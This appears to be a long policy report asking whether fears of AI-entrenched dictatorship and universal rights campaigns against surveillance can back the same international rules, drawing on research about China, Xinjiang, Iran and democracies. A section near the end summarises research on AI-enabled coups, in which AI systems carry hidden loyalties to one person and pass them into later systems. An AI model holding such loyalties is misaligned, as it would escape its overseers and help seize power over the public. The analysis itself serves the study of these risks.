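# AI surveillance in autocracies and democracies: can fears of permanent dictatorship and universal rights campaigns support the same international rules?

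## What do the two agendas want, and which governments do they have in mind?

AI surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to identify people, track their movements, read what they write and predict their behaviour. Governments of every kind now use it. Police forces run facial recognition on city cameras, security agencies scan online messages, and ministries combine records they once kept separate. Much of this is mass surveillance, which monitors whole populations or crowds without suspicion of any particular person, although writers differ on exactly what counts.

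Two groups want international limits on AI surveillance. One fears that the technology could make a dictatorship permanent, and when its members name a country, they usually name China. The other consists of civil liberties and human rights organisations, which hold every government to the same standard and put much of their effort into stopping police forces in democracies from scanning faces. It is unclear whether the same rules could satisfy both groups, since a diplomat who wants to contain Beijing may want a different treaty from a campaigner who wants to restrain the police in London.

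### What AI adds to surveillance

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used human staff to watch a whole society for four decades. AI changes the scale, precision and cost of such work, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Officers once had to sit in cars watching people, open their letters and look through photographs. Software now does most of this work, so watching one more person takes little extra labour. In Olvera (2024), *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, the economist Martin Beraja explains that such systems give a government short of money the deterrent effect of a police patrol without paying officers' wages. He adds that autocracies that buy them may even come to look less violent, because they can deter unrest before it starts.

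Face recognition is the most visible part of AI surveillance. The software turns a face into a set of numbers and measures how closely they match the numbers it holds for other faces. Joining records is less visible and may matter more. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) describes how a state can combine databases that officials set up for unrelated purposes, then search them for signs of disloyalty: whom a person has called, which rally their phone was near, which hashtag they shared. Language software can also scan millions of messages for keywords or sentiment. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the constitution. Sorting through the recordings used to be impractical, but AI could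 transcribe and interpret them all to form a rough picture of most citizens' loyalties.

AI surveillance has often fallen short in practice. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022) describes a project that installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016. Total crime in Punjab then stayed flat or rose for several years. People he spoke to in the Philippines regarded their government's Chinese equipment as mostly "security theater". Systems that do little against crime can still cause harm. Feldstein told Olvera that public security agencies tend to exaggerate what their systems can do, and people who believe the exaggeration may stay at home. His examples also predate the language models that now make it practical to read text in bulk.

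### Live and retrospective facial recognition

The police use facial recognition in two ways, which laws often treat differently. In live facial recognition, cameras film passers-by and software compares each face, as it appears, with a watchlist of images of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police first deployed it in August 2016, but MPs did not debate it until November 2024, according to Privacy International's *Toward Regulation*. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer searches a face database after the event for a match to a stored image, perhaps from a security camera or a social media post. India's government announced in 2020 that it had used facial recognition to identify more than 1,000 participants in that February's Delhi riots. World Politics Review's *The Troubling Rise of Facial Recognition Technology in Democracies* discusses this case alongside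 the practices of Russia, China and the United Arab Emirates. American police departments also used retrospective facial recognition to find suspects after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

Live and retrospective facial recognition intrude on different people. A live system checks everyone who walks past, even if the watchlist is short. A retrospective search starts from one face, but it works only if that person is already in the database, which gives the police a reason to collect as many faces as they can. By 2016 more than half of American adults were in a police recognition database, according to the International Network of Civil Liberties Organisations' introduction to a global survey, in Statewatch's *In focus*. Footage of a demonstration also stays searchable for as long as somebody keeps it. The European Union's AI Act, as summarised by IDOS (2025), a German development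 research institute, bans real-time use in public outside narrow exceptions. A ban worded this way leaves later searches to other rules.

### Which governments use it

Nobody knows precisely how many countries use AI surveillance. The best-known attempt at a count is Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index, compiled from open sources and published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019), a Washington think tank. He found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Of these, 64 used facial recognition, 56 used "safe city" platforms, which connect large numbers of cameras and sensors, and 52 used "smart policing". About 51 percent of advanced democracies had at least one such system, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies and 41 percent of the countries in between.

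Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, found AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries, 78 of which had public facial recognition. This total is not strictly comparable with the 2019 one because the update added social media monitoring as a category. Of the 97 countries, 52 were democracies by the ratings of V-Dem, a research project that classifies political systems. About half of the world's countries are democracies, so this is roughly the share one would expect if the form of government made no difference to who acquires the technology. Military spending was a better guide in the 2019 data, where 40 of the 50 biggest spenders had AI surveillance. These figures are old, but the World Bank still relied on the 2019 total in August 2026, noting that it was probably a lower bound.

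The index records only whether a technology is present, so a country with one trial counts the same as China. Feldstein, who had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, did not try to grade how heavily or how lawfully each government used its systems. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, objected that the 2019 comparison misjudged how much heavier use is in China than in Western democracies. The objection is fair as far as it goes, because the counts show that democracies have the tools but not that they use them as much or as badly. Feldstein himself judged autocratic and semi-autocratic governments more prone to abuse. Beraja's data, which Olvera reports, fit that judgment. Mature democracies that imported surveillance AI did not become less democratic, while weak democracies did, whether they bought from China or from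 the United States, though the data do not show whether the purchase or the decline came first. But the counts also miss some uses of the technology, since the 2022 update leaves out the automated border controls common in airports.

### What each side claims

Lock-in here means that a form of rule has become so stable that the people living under it can no longer change it. According to the lock-in argument, AI surveillance could bring a repressive government to that point, mainly by exposing opponents before they can organise, and this would be a catastrophe, not only an abuse, because it would not end. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes a regime that lasts for centuries or millennia, an outcome it considers as bad as human extinction or worse. Surveillance is only one of the technologies involved, along with autonomous weapons and AI systems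 that could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. 80,000 Hours considers the outcome unlikely, and its highly simplified calculation puts the chance below 1 percent. The argument therefore depends much more on how large and lasting the harm would be than on its probability.

A rights campaign is an effort by civil society groups to ban or limit a surveillance technology because it violates human rights, whichever government uses it. *When bodies become data* (2021), by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, makes a typical case, which does not depend on forecasts about future AI. Existing human rights law protects privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and equal treatment, and governments may restrict these rights only within strict limits. Campaigners argue that scanning everyone in a public square breaches those limits even if it leads to no arrests,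 because people who know that a camera can identify them may stop going to protests, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

| | Lock-in argument | Rights campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | A repressive government that nobody can remove | Loss of privacy, free expression, assembly and equal treatment |
| When it occurs | Mostly in the future, as AI improves | Now |
| Who suffers it | Everyone under the regime, and later generations | People whom the police scan, misidentify or deter, often protesters and minorities |
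| Governments usually named | China first, then other autocracies; sometimes the United States | Any; often Britain, the United States, India and EU members as well as China |
| Remedy asked for | Chip export controls, a coalition of democracies, a taboo on AI-enabled repression | Bans, moratoria, legal safeguards and remedies for victims |
| What would count as success | No government becomes impossible to remove | No government monitors the public without suspicion |

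### How the texts name their targets

Amodei ranks the actors he worries about by severity. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines strength in AI, an autocratic government and a working high-tech surveillance state, including the system it has used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Then come democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, including his own. His first remedy is that nobody should sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to China, which is a selective measure because it targets a named state. For democracies, he wants domestic mass surveillance to be a red line, a use of AI that the law prohibits outright. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share the AI supply chain, deny it to outsiders, and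 require members to reject AI-powered repression.

ARTICLE 19's recommendations contain no such ranking and are addressed to "States". It says states should ban biometric mass surveillance, which identifies people by their bodies or behaviour, and emotion recognition, software that purports to read feelings from faces or voices. It also says states and companies should suspend all other biometric technologies until they can guarantee compliance with human rights law. These rules would be the same for every state that accepts them. The civil liberties network behind the survey on Statewatch also takes a universal approach, opening with the words "From Delhi to Detroit, Budapest to Bogota".

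The contrast probably comes partly from where each side has leverage. A campaigner in London can write to MPs, sue the police and brief journalists. People outside China can do little of this to the Chinese Ministry of Public Security, so those who fear it most turn to what foreign governments control, chiefly chip exports. Each side's choice of target states therefore partly reflects the tools it has, and is a poor guide to which states it would exempt if it had the choice.

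Neither camp is uniform. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a long review of Amodei's essay by a writer more worried than he is about AI catastrophe, supports the chip controls but rejects the adversarial framing. It names the United States as the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls it strange to cite China's surveillance state as a reason for arming America when, as Amodei concedes, the most likely victims are the Chinese themselves. 80,000 Hours lists the collapse of a democracy as one route to permanent totalitarianism, and Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, describes the danger without singling out any regime.

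Rights advocates disagree mainly over remedies. Some want to ban whole categories of technology, as Portland, Oregon, did with facial recognition. Others would accept a law with proper safeguards, and Privacy International saw some progress when the British home secretary acknowledged in July 2025 that the government intended to create a governance framework for facial recognition. A few advocates come close to the lock-in argument. Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) summarises an op-ed in which Jon Penney and Bruce Schneier argue that the chilling effect of mass surveillance would corrode democracy and social progress. Their argument concerns a society's long-term future as well as the rights of the people being watched.

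### Three senses of "incompatible"

Two agendas can hinder each other in a negotiation in three ways, and people who call these two incompatible do not always say which of the three they mean.

The two agendas' demands may contradict each other. For example, one side might insist that democracies stay free to run mass surveillance on foreigners while the other insists on banning it for everyone. This conflict is plausible because Amodei's red line covers *domestic* surveillance, and he wants democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. A domestic-only rule, which protects a state's own citizens or residents but does not restrict surveillance of foreigners, might suit that programme but would not satisfy an organisation that derives its demands from universal rights.

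Or the demands may be compatible but still compete for allies, time and concessions. A government that has used up its goodwill persuading allies to stop selling chip-making tools to China may have nothing left to offer them in exchange for a limit on police facial recognition. Whether this happens depends on circumstances, and pursuing the demands in a different order might prevent it.

Finally, pursuing one agenda may damage the credibility of the other. If a minister condemns face-scanning in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, while police in the minister's own country scan shoppers, Chinese diplomats have an easy reply. One agenda can also make the other more credible, and Amodei is counting on this. He wants democracies to draw a hard line against their own abuses first, then use that precedent to build an international taboo.

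## Why might AI surveillance make an autocracy permanent?

Some dictatorships have fallen to revolts and others to foreign armies. In other cases, powerful insiders turned on the ruler, soldiers or police refused an order, or the dictator died and the successor chose to govern differently. People who fear lock-in think AI could prevent each of these endings. Software could find opponents while they are still few and scattered. Machines could do the work of soldiers and police officers, so a ruler would no longer depend on their consent. A state with strong enough AI might also be able to fend off any foreign power trying to free its population. If all of this happened, its rulers, or their machines, could keep the regime in place indefinitely.

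Most of these steps do not mention dictatorship at all:

| Step in the argument | Does it refer to the form of government? |
|---|---|
| Dictatorships have ended through revolt, elite defection, refusal by enforcers, succession crises or outside pressure | Yes; elected governments can also lose office at the polls |
| AI can find dissent before it spreads | No |
| AI can replace the people who enforce orders | No |
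| No outside power can then undo the regime | No, but the state has to be a strong one |
| The loss of freedom may therefore last indefinitely | Only in that the rulers no longer face elections they could lose |

The later steps apply equally to a dictator and to an elected leader who uses the same tools to stay in power after losing an election. They don't apply well to a weak autocracy that rents its surveillance systems from abroad, because its suppliers and neighbours keep some power over it.

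### Succession as the weak point

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments, as he uses the term, try to change how people behave, and they need terror and a single ruling party to do it. He asked whether the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao were short-lived by accident or because such regimes cannot last.

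He concluded that these regimes could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Economic failure did not bring down the communist regimes, whose hold on power was very secure even while millions were starving. They changed when new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union collapsed.

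Caplan thinks these successors lost their zeal largely because a freer world existed next door. Senior officials travelled, saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and stopped believing in their own system. A regime can shut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it learns nothing from abroad and falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not face this problem, and neither would a few totalitarian blocs that divided the planet between them, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He repeated the figure on Econlib (2008), an economics site, and admitted it involved guesswork.

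Caplan's view of surveillance weakens the case for citing him in support of the lock-in argument. He thought Orwell's telescreen, a television that watches its viewers, would help the police root out dissent but was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". After Stalin, the Soviet authorities kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so they had little need for better surveillance. The danger to the system came from secret sceptics inside the party, and watching the public does little to expose them. Caplan worried instead about technologies that might solve the succession problem, such as brain scans to test loyalty, genetic screening, and treatments that would keep a dictator alive.

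Much of this reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary authoritarian governments. Caplan notes that they have often lasted without any new technology, because many of them give their citizens a tolerable life and can let them see other countries at little risk. He thought China had moved from totalitarian to authoritarian rule after Mao. The political scientist Larry Diamond disagreed about present-day China, calling its system "neo totalitarian" when he opened the Hoover Institution panel discussion *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025). If Caplan's label still fits, China already had a durable type of government before it began using face recognition, and AI would be adding to a stability that has other causes.

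Caplan favoured leaving individuals free to use new technologies while subjecting government to "heavy scrutiny", and he did not limit that scrutiny to dictatorships. But he feared that supranational bodies might gradually grow into a world government. His chapter therefore supports international rules limiting what every state may do with surveillance, though it offers much less support for a powerful global agency to enforce them.

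### From dystopia to powerful AI

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction and an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Civilisation survives in such a dystopia but remains stuck in a terrible form. Ord divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, gives *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the standard example of the middle kind, an "enforced" dystopia, which some people impose on the rest. Surveillance would help maintain this kind of dystopia. Ord's test is whether humanity can recover, so a regime that killed millions and fell after forty years would be a horror but would not qualify unless it did lasting damage to humanity's prospects.

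Neither Caplan nor Ord explains in detail how a government could keep the same aims for centuries. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman address that problem in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. They argue that such systems could store a detailed specification of a set of goals, copy it without error and check later systems against it. An institution run by these systems could then pursue the same goals for millions of years, as long as no outside force was strong enough to stop it. If they are right, the succession problem disappears, because no heir with doubts ever takes over. They claim that this would become technically possible, but don't predict that anyone will do it.

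Amodei's January 2026 essay made surveillance central to the argument again. It describes AI that would be more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and would run in millions of copies. He thinks this AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A government could then list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who never make their disagreement explicit in what they say or do. Caplan found that the telescreen lacked this ability to identify hidden dissenters. A politburo that had it could avoid promoting the next Gorbachev. However, nobody has shown that software can reliably detect a belief that a careful official has spent decades hiding, and the claim depends on systems well beyond those that police forces have used so far.

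Amodei also argues that autocracies today need people to carry out repression, and there are often limits to how cruel people are willing to be. AI-controlled armed drones would have no such limits, and he imagines enough of them to follow every citizen. He also includes personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy among the tools an autocrat could use. A ruler who can name every opponent but has to rely on reluctant soldiers may still fall, so a treaty on surveillance alone would address only part of what Amodei fears.

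### How Amodei ranks the threats

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest concern and democracies with strong AI second, based on who has the most access to AI, who starts with the most political power, and who has a history of repression. China is a concern on all three counts. He thinks it is second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, and that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but a government might get around them because AI tools need so few operators.

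Of Amodei's criteria, only the history of repression has much to do with the form of government. The others measure capacity. Amodei describes North Korea as more repressive than China, but he places it in a group below democracies such as the United States because it has almost no AI industry. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres could seize them and run other people's models, but they could not develop better ones. AI companies come last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. The order would change if China, which ranks first, fell well behind in AI, or if a leading democracy became much more repressive.

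### Unrest and police purchases in China

Much of the argument concerns machines that do not exist yet, but researchers can already test whether AI surveillance helps a government suppress protest. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, a 2019 article about Xi Jinping's surveillance state, described Chinese officials using data to anticipate protests and act before they grew, but it did not measure how well this worked. The most ambitious attempt to measure this is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which linked records of unrest in China to purchases by its police.

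The researchers took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. These included protests, public demands, and threats such as calls for a boycott. To measure purchases, they searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out those won by 7,837 Chinese companies that work on facial recognition. Police forces and other public security bodies had issued 28,023 of these contracts. The researchers then compared prefectures, the level of local government below the province, from one quarter to the next.

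Police bought more surveillance software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, purchases in the following quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. That increase in unrest is about 18 episodes, while the average prefecture had between two and three a quarter. Purchases had barely moved before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. A booming city might still have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest that they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. There is no obvious reason for the weather to affect software budgets except through unrest. With this method, the estimated rise in purchases was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

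The study also used weather to test whether the purchases worked. Some weather makes unrest more likely, and this effect was smaller where the police already owned a lot of AI. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no such difference, so the result does not simply reflect some places buying more technology than others. Police forces that bought the systems also hired fewer new staff afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small sign that software can take over some of the work of enforcers, although desk officers can still refuse orders.

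Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, companies were also producing about 49 percent more software, including products for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which government spending on repression funds innovation that strengthens repression. This cycle may matter more to the lock-in argument than the effect on protests, because it is a reason to expect the government's advantage to grow.

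This evidence has limits. The researchers identified face recognition contracts by the seller, so some may have been for other products. They also counted only unrest that reached the news. They found similar totals in reports from Radio Free Asia and cite research showing that Chinese censors mostly leave news of local protests alone, but police with better technology may also be better at keeping a small protest out of the press. The researchers do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, and in a footnote they describe the technology as one component of the state's capacity for coercion.

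A second line of research examines how rulers use the information they gain from surveillance. Dictators usually cannot tell who their real opponents are, because everyone has reason to feign loyalty, so they spend money on keeping the whole population content. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, argues that digital surveillance removes this problem by letting the police identify radicals, so that a ruler can arrest them and spend less on everybody else. Xu tested this by comparing changes in Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance at different times. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science site, arrests of activists rose and the provision of public goods fell. If so, AI both helps an autocracy survive and weakens one of the reasons that autocrats have had to govern tolerably.

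### Xinjiang

The best-documented case of AI-assisted repression is that of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, in north-western China. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used there and reported in 2019 that it fed a central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The system combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and household visits, then flagged people for officers to investigate, which could happen just because someone used an unusual amount of electricity. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in the region may amount to crimes against humanity.

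Xinjiang shows that a government can already use such tools against an entire population group. But officials there still gathered much of the data, knocked on doors and ran the detention centres, so it does not show that the tools can work without people. Surveillance across China as a whole also seems to rely on people. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe how digital technology has merged with grassroots organisations and supplements local human control. Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told the Hoover Institution panel that the emphasis has moved from informants to data since the early 2000s. Police command centres that began in cities now report to the provinces, and Weber cited an estimate that the authorities can see what about a fifth of the population is doing.

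Beraja and colleagues' evidence on unrest is also less complete for Xinjiang. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 percent of the region's public security AI contracts. Their figures are therefore more informative about ordinary Chinese prefectures than about the place where the state has used surveillance most harshly.

### Why prediction may fail

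*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) most directly challenges the idea of early detection. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold above which it flags a person. If the threshold is low, the police harass many harmless people and make enemies of them, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. This tradeoff is worse because dissidents are rare. If a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

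The arithmetic is correct, but Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate its implications when they write that no amount of processing power can change it. The result depends on the assumed accuracy of 99 percent. A system that was 99.999 percent accurate would wrongly flag about ten people. Even the 99 percent system cuts a million suspects to 10,000, and a government with plenty of AI could examine those people more closely without the human analysts whose workload is the bottleneck in their account.

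Their other reasons would be harder to overcome with better engineering. People change their behaviour once they know what the police look for: they invent new slang, leave their phones at home and stop posting in public. Local officials hide trouble or exaggerate it, depending on what their superiors want to hear. In both cases the software learns from false information. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, drew on work by the political scientist Eddie Yang to explain to Truex that censorship and self-censorship leave a system with few examples of truly subversive speech. The system may therefore fail in a crisis, when people suddenly begin to say what they had kept to themselves. Roberts accepts that AI could make a government less dependent on human agents with motives of their own, but she expects activists to adapt as well, with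 each side responding to the other.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that a government caught between the two kinds of error will swing from one to the other, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's zero-covid policy. Green, yellow or red health codes on people's phones determined who could travel or even leave home. Many people were quarantined without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That October, a protester hung banners on a Beijing bridge attacking the country's leadership. In November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. On 7 December the government announced the most sweeping relaxation of covid restrictions since the pandemic began.

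This is good evidence that a heavily monitored population can still protest on a large scale and win concessions, but it is weaker evidence against lock-in. The health codes sorted people mainly by their risk of infection, so they did little to test whether AI can predict dissent. The Communist Party also stayed in power after the policy ended. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the authorities went on to detain or pressure some of the protesters and to suppress public discussion of what had happened. A regime that can retreat when it must and punish the organisers afterwards may last longer than one that never gives way.

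In Iran, a harsher example, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women went on defying it. The cameras also failed to prevent the uprising of January 2026, which Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as the largest protests since 1979. The regime survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot people. It brought in foreign militias to help, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A ruler with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about whether armed men would fire, which is why the argument depends so heavily on machines replacing human enforcers.

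### How people get used to being watched

Drawing on research in China, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* that constant monitoring makes people follow rules because they police themselves and one another. They argue that this effect weakens over time, as people get used to the cameras and revise their sense of how risky it is to disobey. A government might then have to punish more people to keep others afraid.

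Habit can also help a government, because people who have stopped noticing a surveillance system may have stopped resenting it. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports an experiment that gave college students in two regions of China different information about how surveillance operated. Digital monitoring did less damage to trust between people than monitoring by human informants. Xu attributes this to the fact that no person intrudes on anyone's private life. Cameras may not give people somebody to hate in the way the Stasi's informers did in East Germany.

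*Knowing Is Disturbing*, a study that combined a survey with 50 long interviews in ten Chinese localities, found that learning about the repressive side of digital control upset people and worsened their opinion of it. Surveillance deters only those who know about it, and they are also the most likely to resent it. A ruler could avoid this problem with a system that identified opponents secretly and didn't need to frighten anyone, but it would have to be as accurate as Amodei expects. Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that it would be.

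### What a few years can reveal about permanence

A study covering a few years cannot show that a regime will last for centuries. A government with a 2 percent chance of falling in any given year would last 50 years on average, and its chance of surviving for a thousand would be about two in a billion. If surveillance halved the yearly risk, the average would rise to 100 years, but surviving for a thousand would still be very unlikely. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the government would need to cut the yearly risk from 2 percent to about 0.07 percent, a nearly thirtyfold reduction, and keep it there through every succession.

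A government's survival for ten years does little to distinguish these cases. A government with a yearly risk of 2 percent survives a decade about 82 percent of the time, and one with a risk of 0.07 percent does so more than 99 percent of the time. The Chinese Communist Party's survival through a decade of facial recognition is therefore weak evidence that the technology has made its rule more durable. Beraja and colleagues could measure the effect of AI on local protests but not on the regime's survival, because the same party governed every prefecture throughout the period. History provides little more evidence, since Caplan points out that the Soviet bloc's governments fell together and essentially count as a single case.

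Short studies can still test some of the steps in the argument. On present evidence, AI surveillance helps a government contain local protest, at least for some years in a rich, well-organised state. It has not prevented mass protest in China or Iran. Nobody can yet test whether machines could replace enforcers or whether outsiders would be unable to intervene, because no government has handed its police and army over to machines. The claim of permanence rests mainly on these untested steps, and also on the expectation that AI will soon be much more capable than the systems in the Chinese data. That expectation is reasonable given how quickly AI has advanced, but better AI would also strengthen a government's opponents if they could get it, and Amodei's pessimism assumes that they could not.

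### A danger to whom?

Some critics accept that AI could entrench the Chinese government but doubt that this would make China a threat to other countries. They argue that the danger a country poses depends on how aggressive it is, and that a democracy can be more aggressive than a dictatorship. They also warn of a security dilemma, in which each side mistakes the other's defensive preparations for aggression and arms itself in response. Treating China as an enemy could then cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.

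Amodei could answer in two ways. He argues that a country with far better AI than the rest could dominate them, and that they could do little to defend themselves. This is a claim about capability that would be just as true of the United States, so it does not address the point about aggression. His other answer comes from his discussion of a balance of power. Even if several countries had equally strong AI and none could conquer another, the world might divide into autocratic spheres like the three powers in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each government could repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI with which to resist, and the harm would be immense even without an invasion.

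That reply works only for someone who counts the freedom of people in other countries as a reason to act, as rights campaigners already do. On that view, Amodei's case against entrenched repression in China does not depend on China being a military threat, and it applies equally to any other state that represses its people in the same way. It does not settle what outsiders should do, because a policy that protects the United States from China may do nothing for people inside China.

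Caplan thought a world of rival blocs could last if all of them were totalitarian, but that every additional independent country raised the chance that one would liberalise and make the others look bad. As long as free countries exist, officials in unfree ones can see what they are missing, and in the past this changed the minds of some of the people at the top. That might not be enough to liberalise a country if AI could identify doubters before they rose to power, or if rulers no longer needed other people to carry out their orders.

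## Does the lock-in argument also apply to democracies?

Caplan's hope that free countries will unsettle unfree ones depends on some countries staying free. A democracy could become a permanent dictatorship in two ways. A small group could seize power suddenly, using AI to do work that once needed thousands of accomplices. Or an elected government could gradually remove the checks on its power over several years, helped by surveillance tools that earlier governments bought for ordinary policing. There is more evidence about the gradual route because it needs only cameras, databases and a compliant parliament, while the sudden one depends on AI that nobody has built yet.

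### A coup with few accomplices

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies, partly because soldiers and officials often refuse to take part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person. An AI company's chief executive could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which they would build into later systems they helped design, including military systems. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outplan and outhack everyone else.

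Plotters could seize power while controlling only part of an army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 troops did the same in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. In each case, the rest of the armed forces stood aside. A country could therefore be at risk after automating only part of its army, especially if it bought the machines in a hurry. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

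Surveillance matters more in a slower version of the coup. A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and keeps the best systems for his own use. His party wins landslides with targeted messages. He watches the population, prosecutes opponents selectively, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign country to claim emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature. He would need few new laws at the start, because governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use in full. Cheap AI labour would let him enforce every minor rule against chosen opponents.

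Davidson and colleagues think that such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely, for the reasons Finnveden gave in earlier work on AI systems that preserve a fixed set of goals. The ruler could also replace the allies who helped with the coup. But they add that other countries could still intervene if the plotters controlled only one state, so lasting control would probably require dominance over the rest of the world or a binding promise from other powers not to interfere. The country most likely to achieve such dominance is the one that leads in AI, and they identify this as the United States now and possibly China in future. By this reasoning, people who fear lock-in have at least as much reason to worry about a coup in the United States as about the Chinese government.

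The argument by Davidson and colleagues depends on AI that beats the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and they make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power with it. Their account of the danger applies to any political system, but their remedies are mostly for democracies. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup, and have independent experts check models for hidden loyalties. These measures need legislatures, courts and companies that can refuse the head of state, and dictators have usually already brought all three under their control.

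### Tools that outlast the government that bought them

Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when an elected leader works within the system to gradually remove checks on his own power. Surveillance makes this easier because each government inherits the equipment, data and contracts of the last. If cameras are already in place to find stolen cars, a new interior minister can also use them to find cars parked near a protest, without asking parliament for money to install them.

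In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined how this happens in practice. They followed six AI systems from countries with different political regimes through ten stages, from the original idea and purchase to testing, oversight and current use. Their sources included procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism. At each stage they looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, such as punishing people before they have done anything or leaving officials unaccountable. They expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies.

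| System | Where | Official purpose | Problems that Sania and colleagues describe | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras | United States | Policing | Officers give vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little | Still expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain | Finding suspects | Operators have wide discretion and no specific law limits them | Still expanding |
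| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | The city scrapped it after bias audits |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Identifying militants | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Security | Arbitrary signs of suspicion, explicit targeting of Uyghurs | Still expanding |
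| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares | Police used it to detain protesters | Still expanding |

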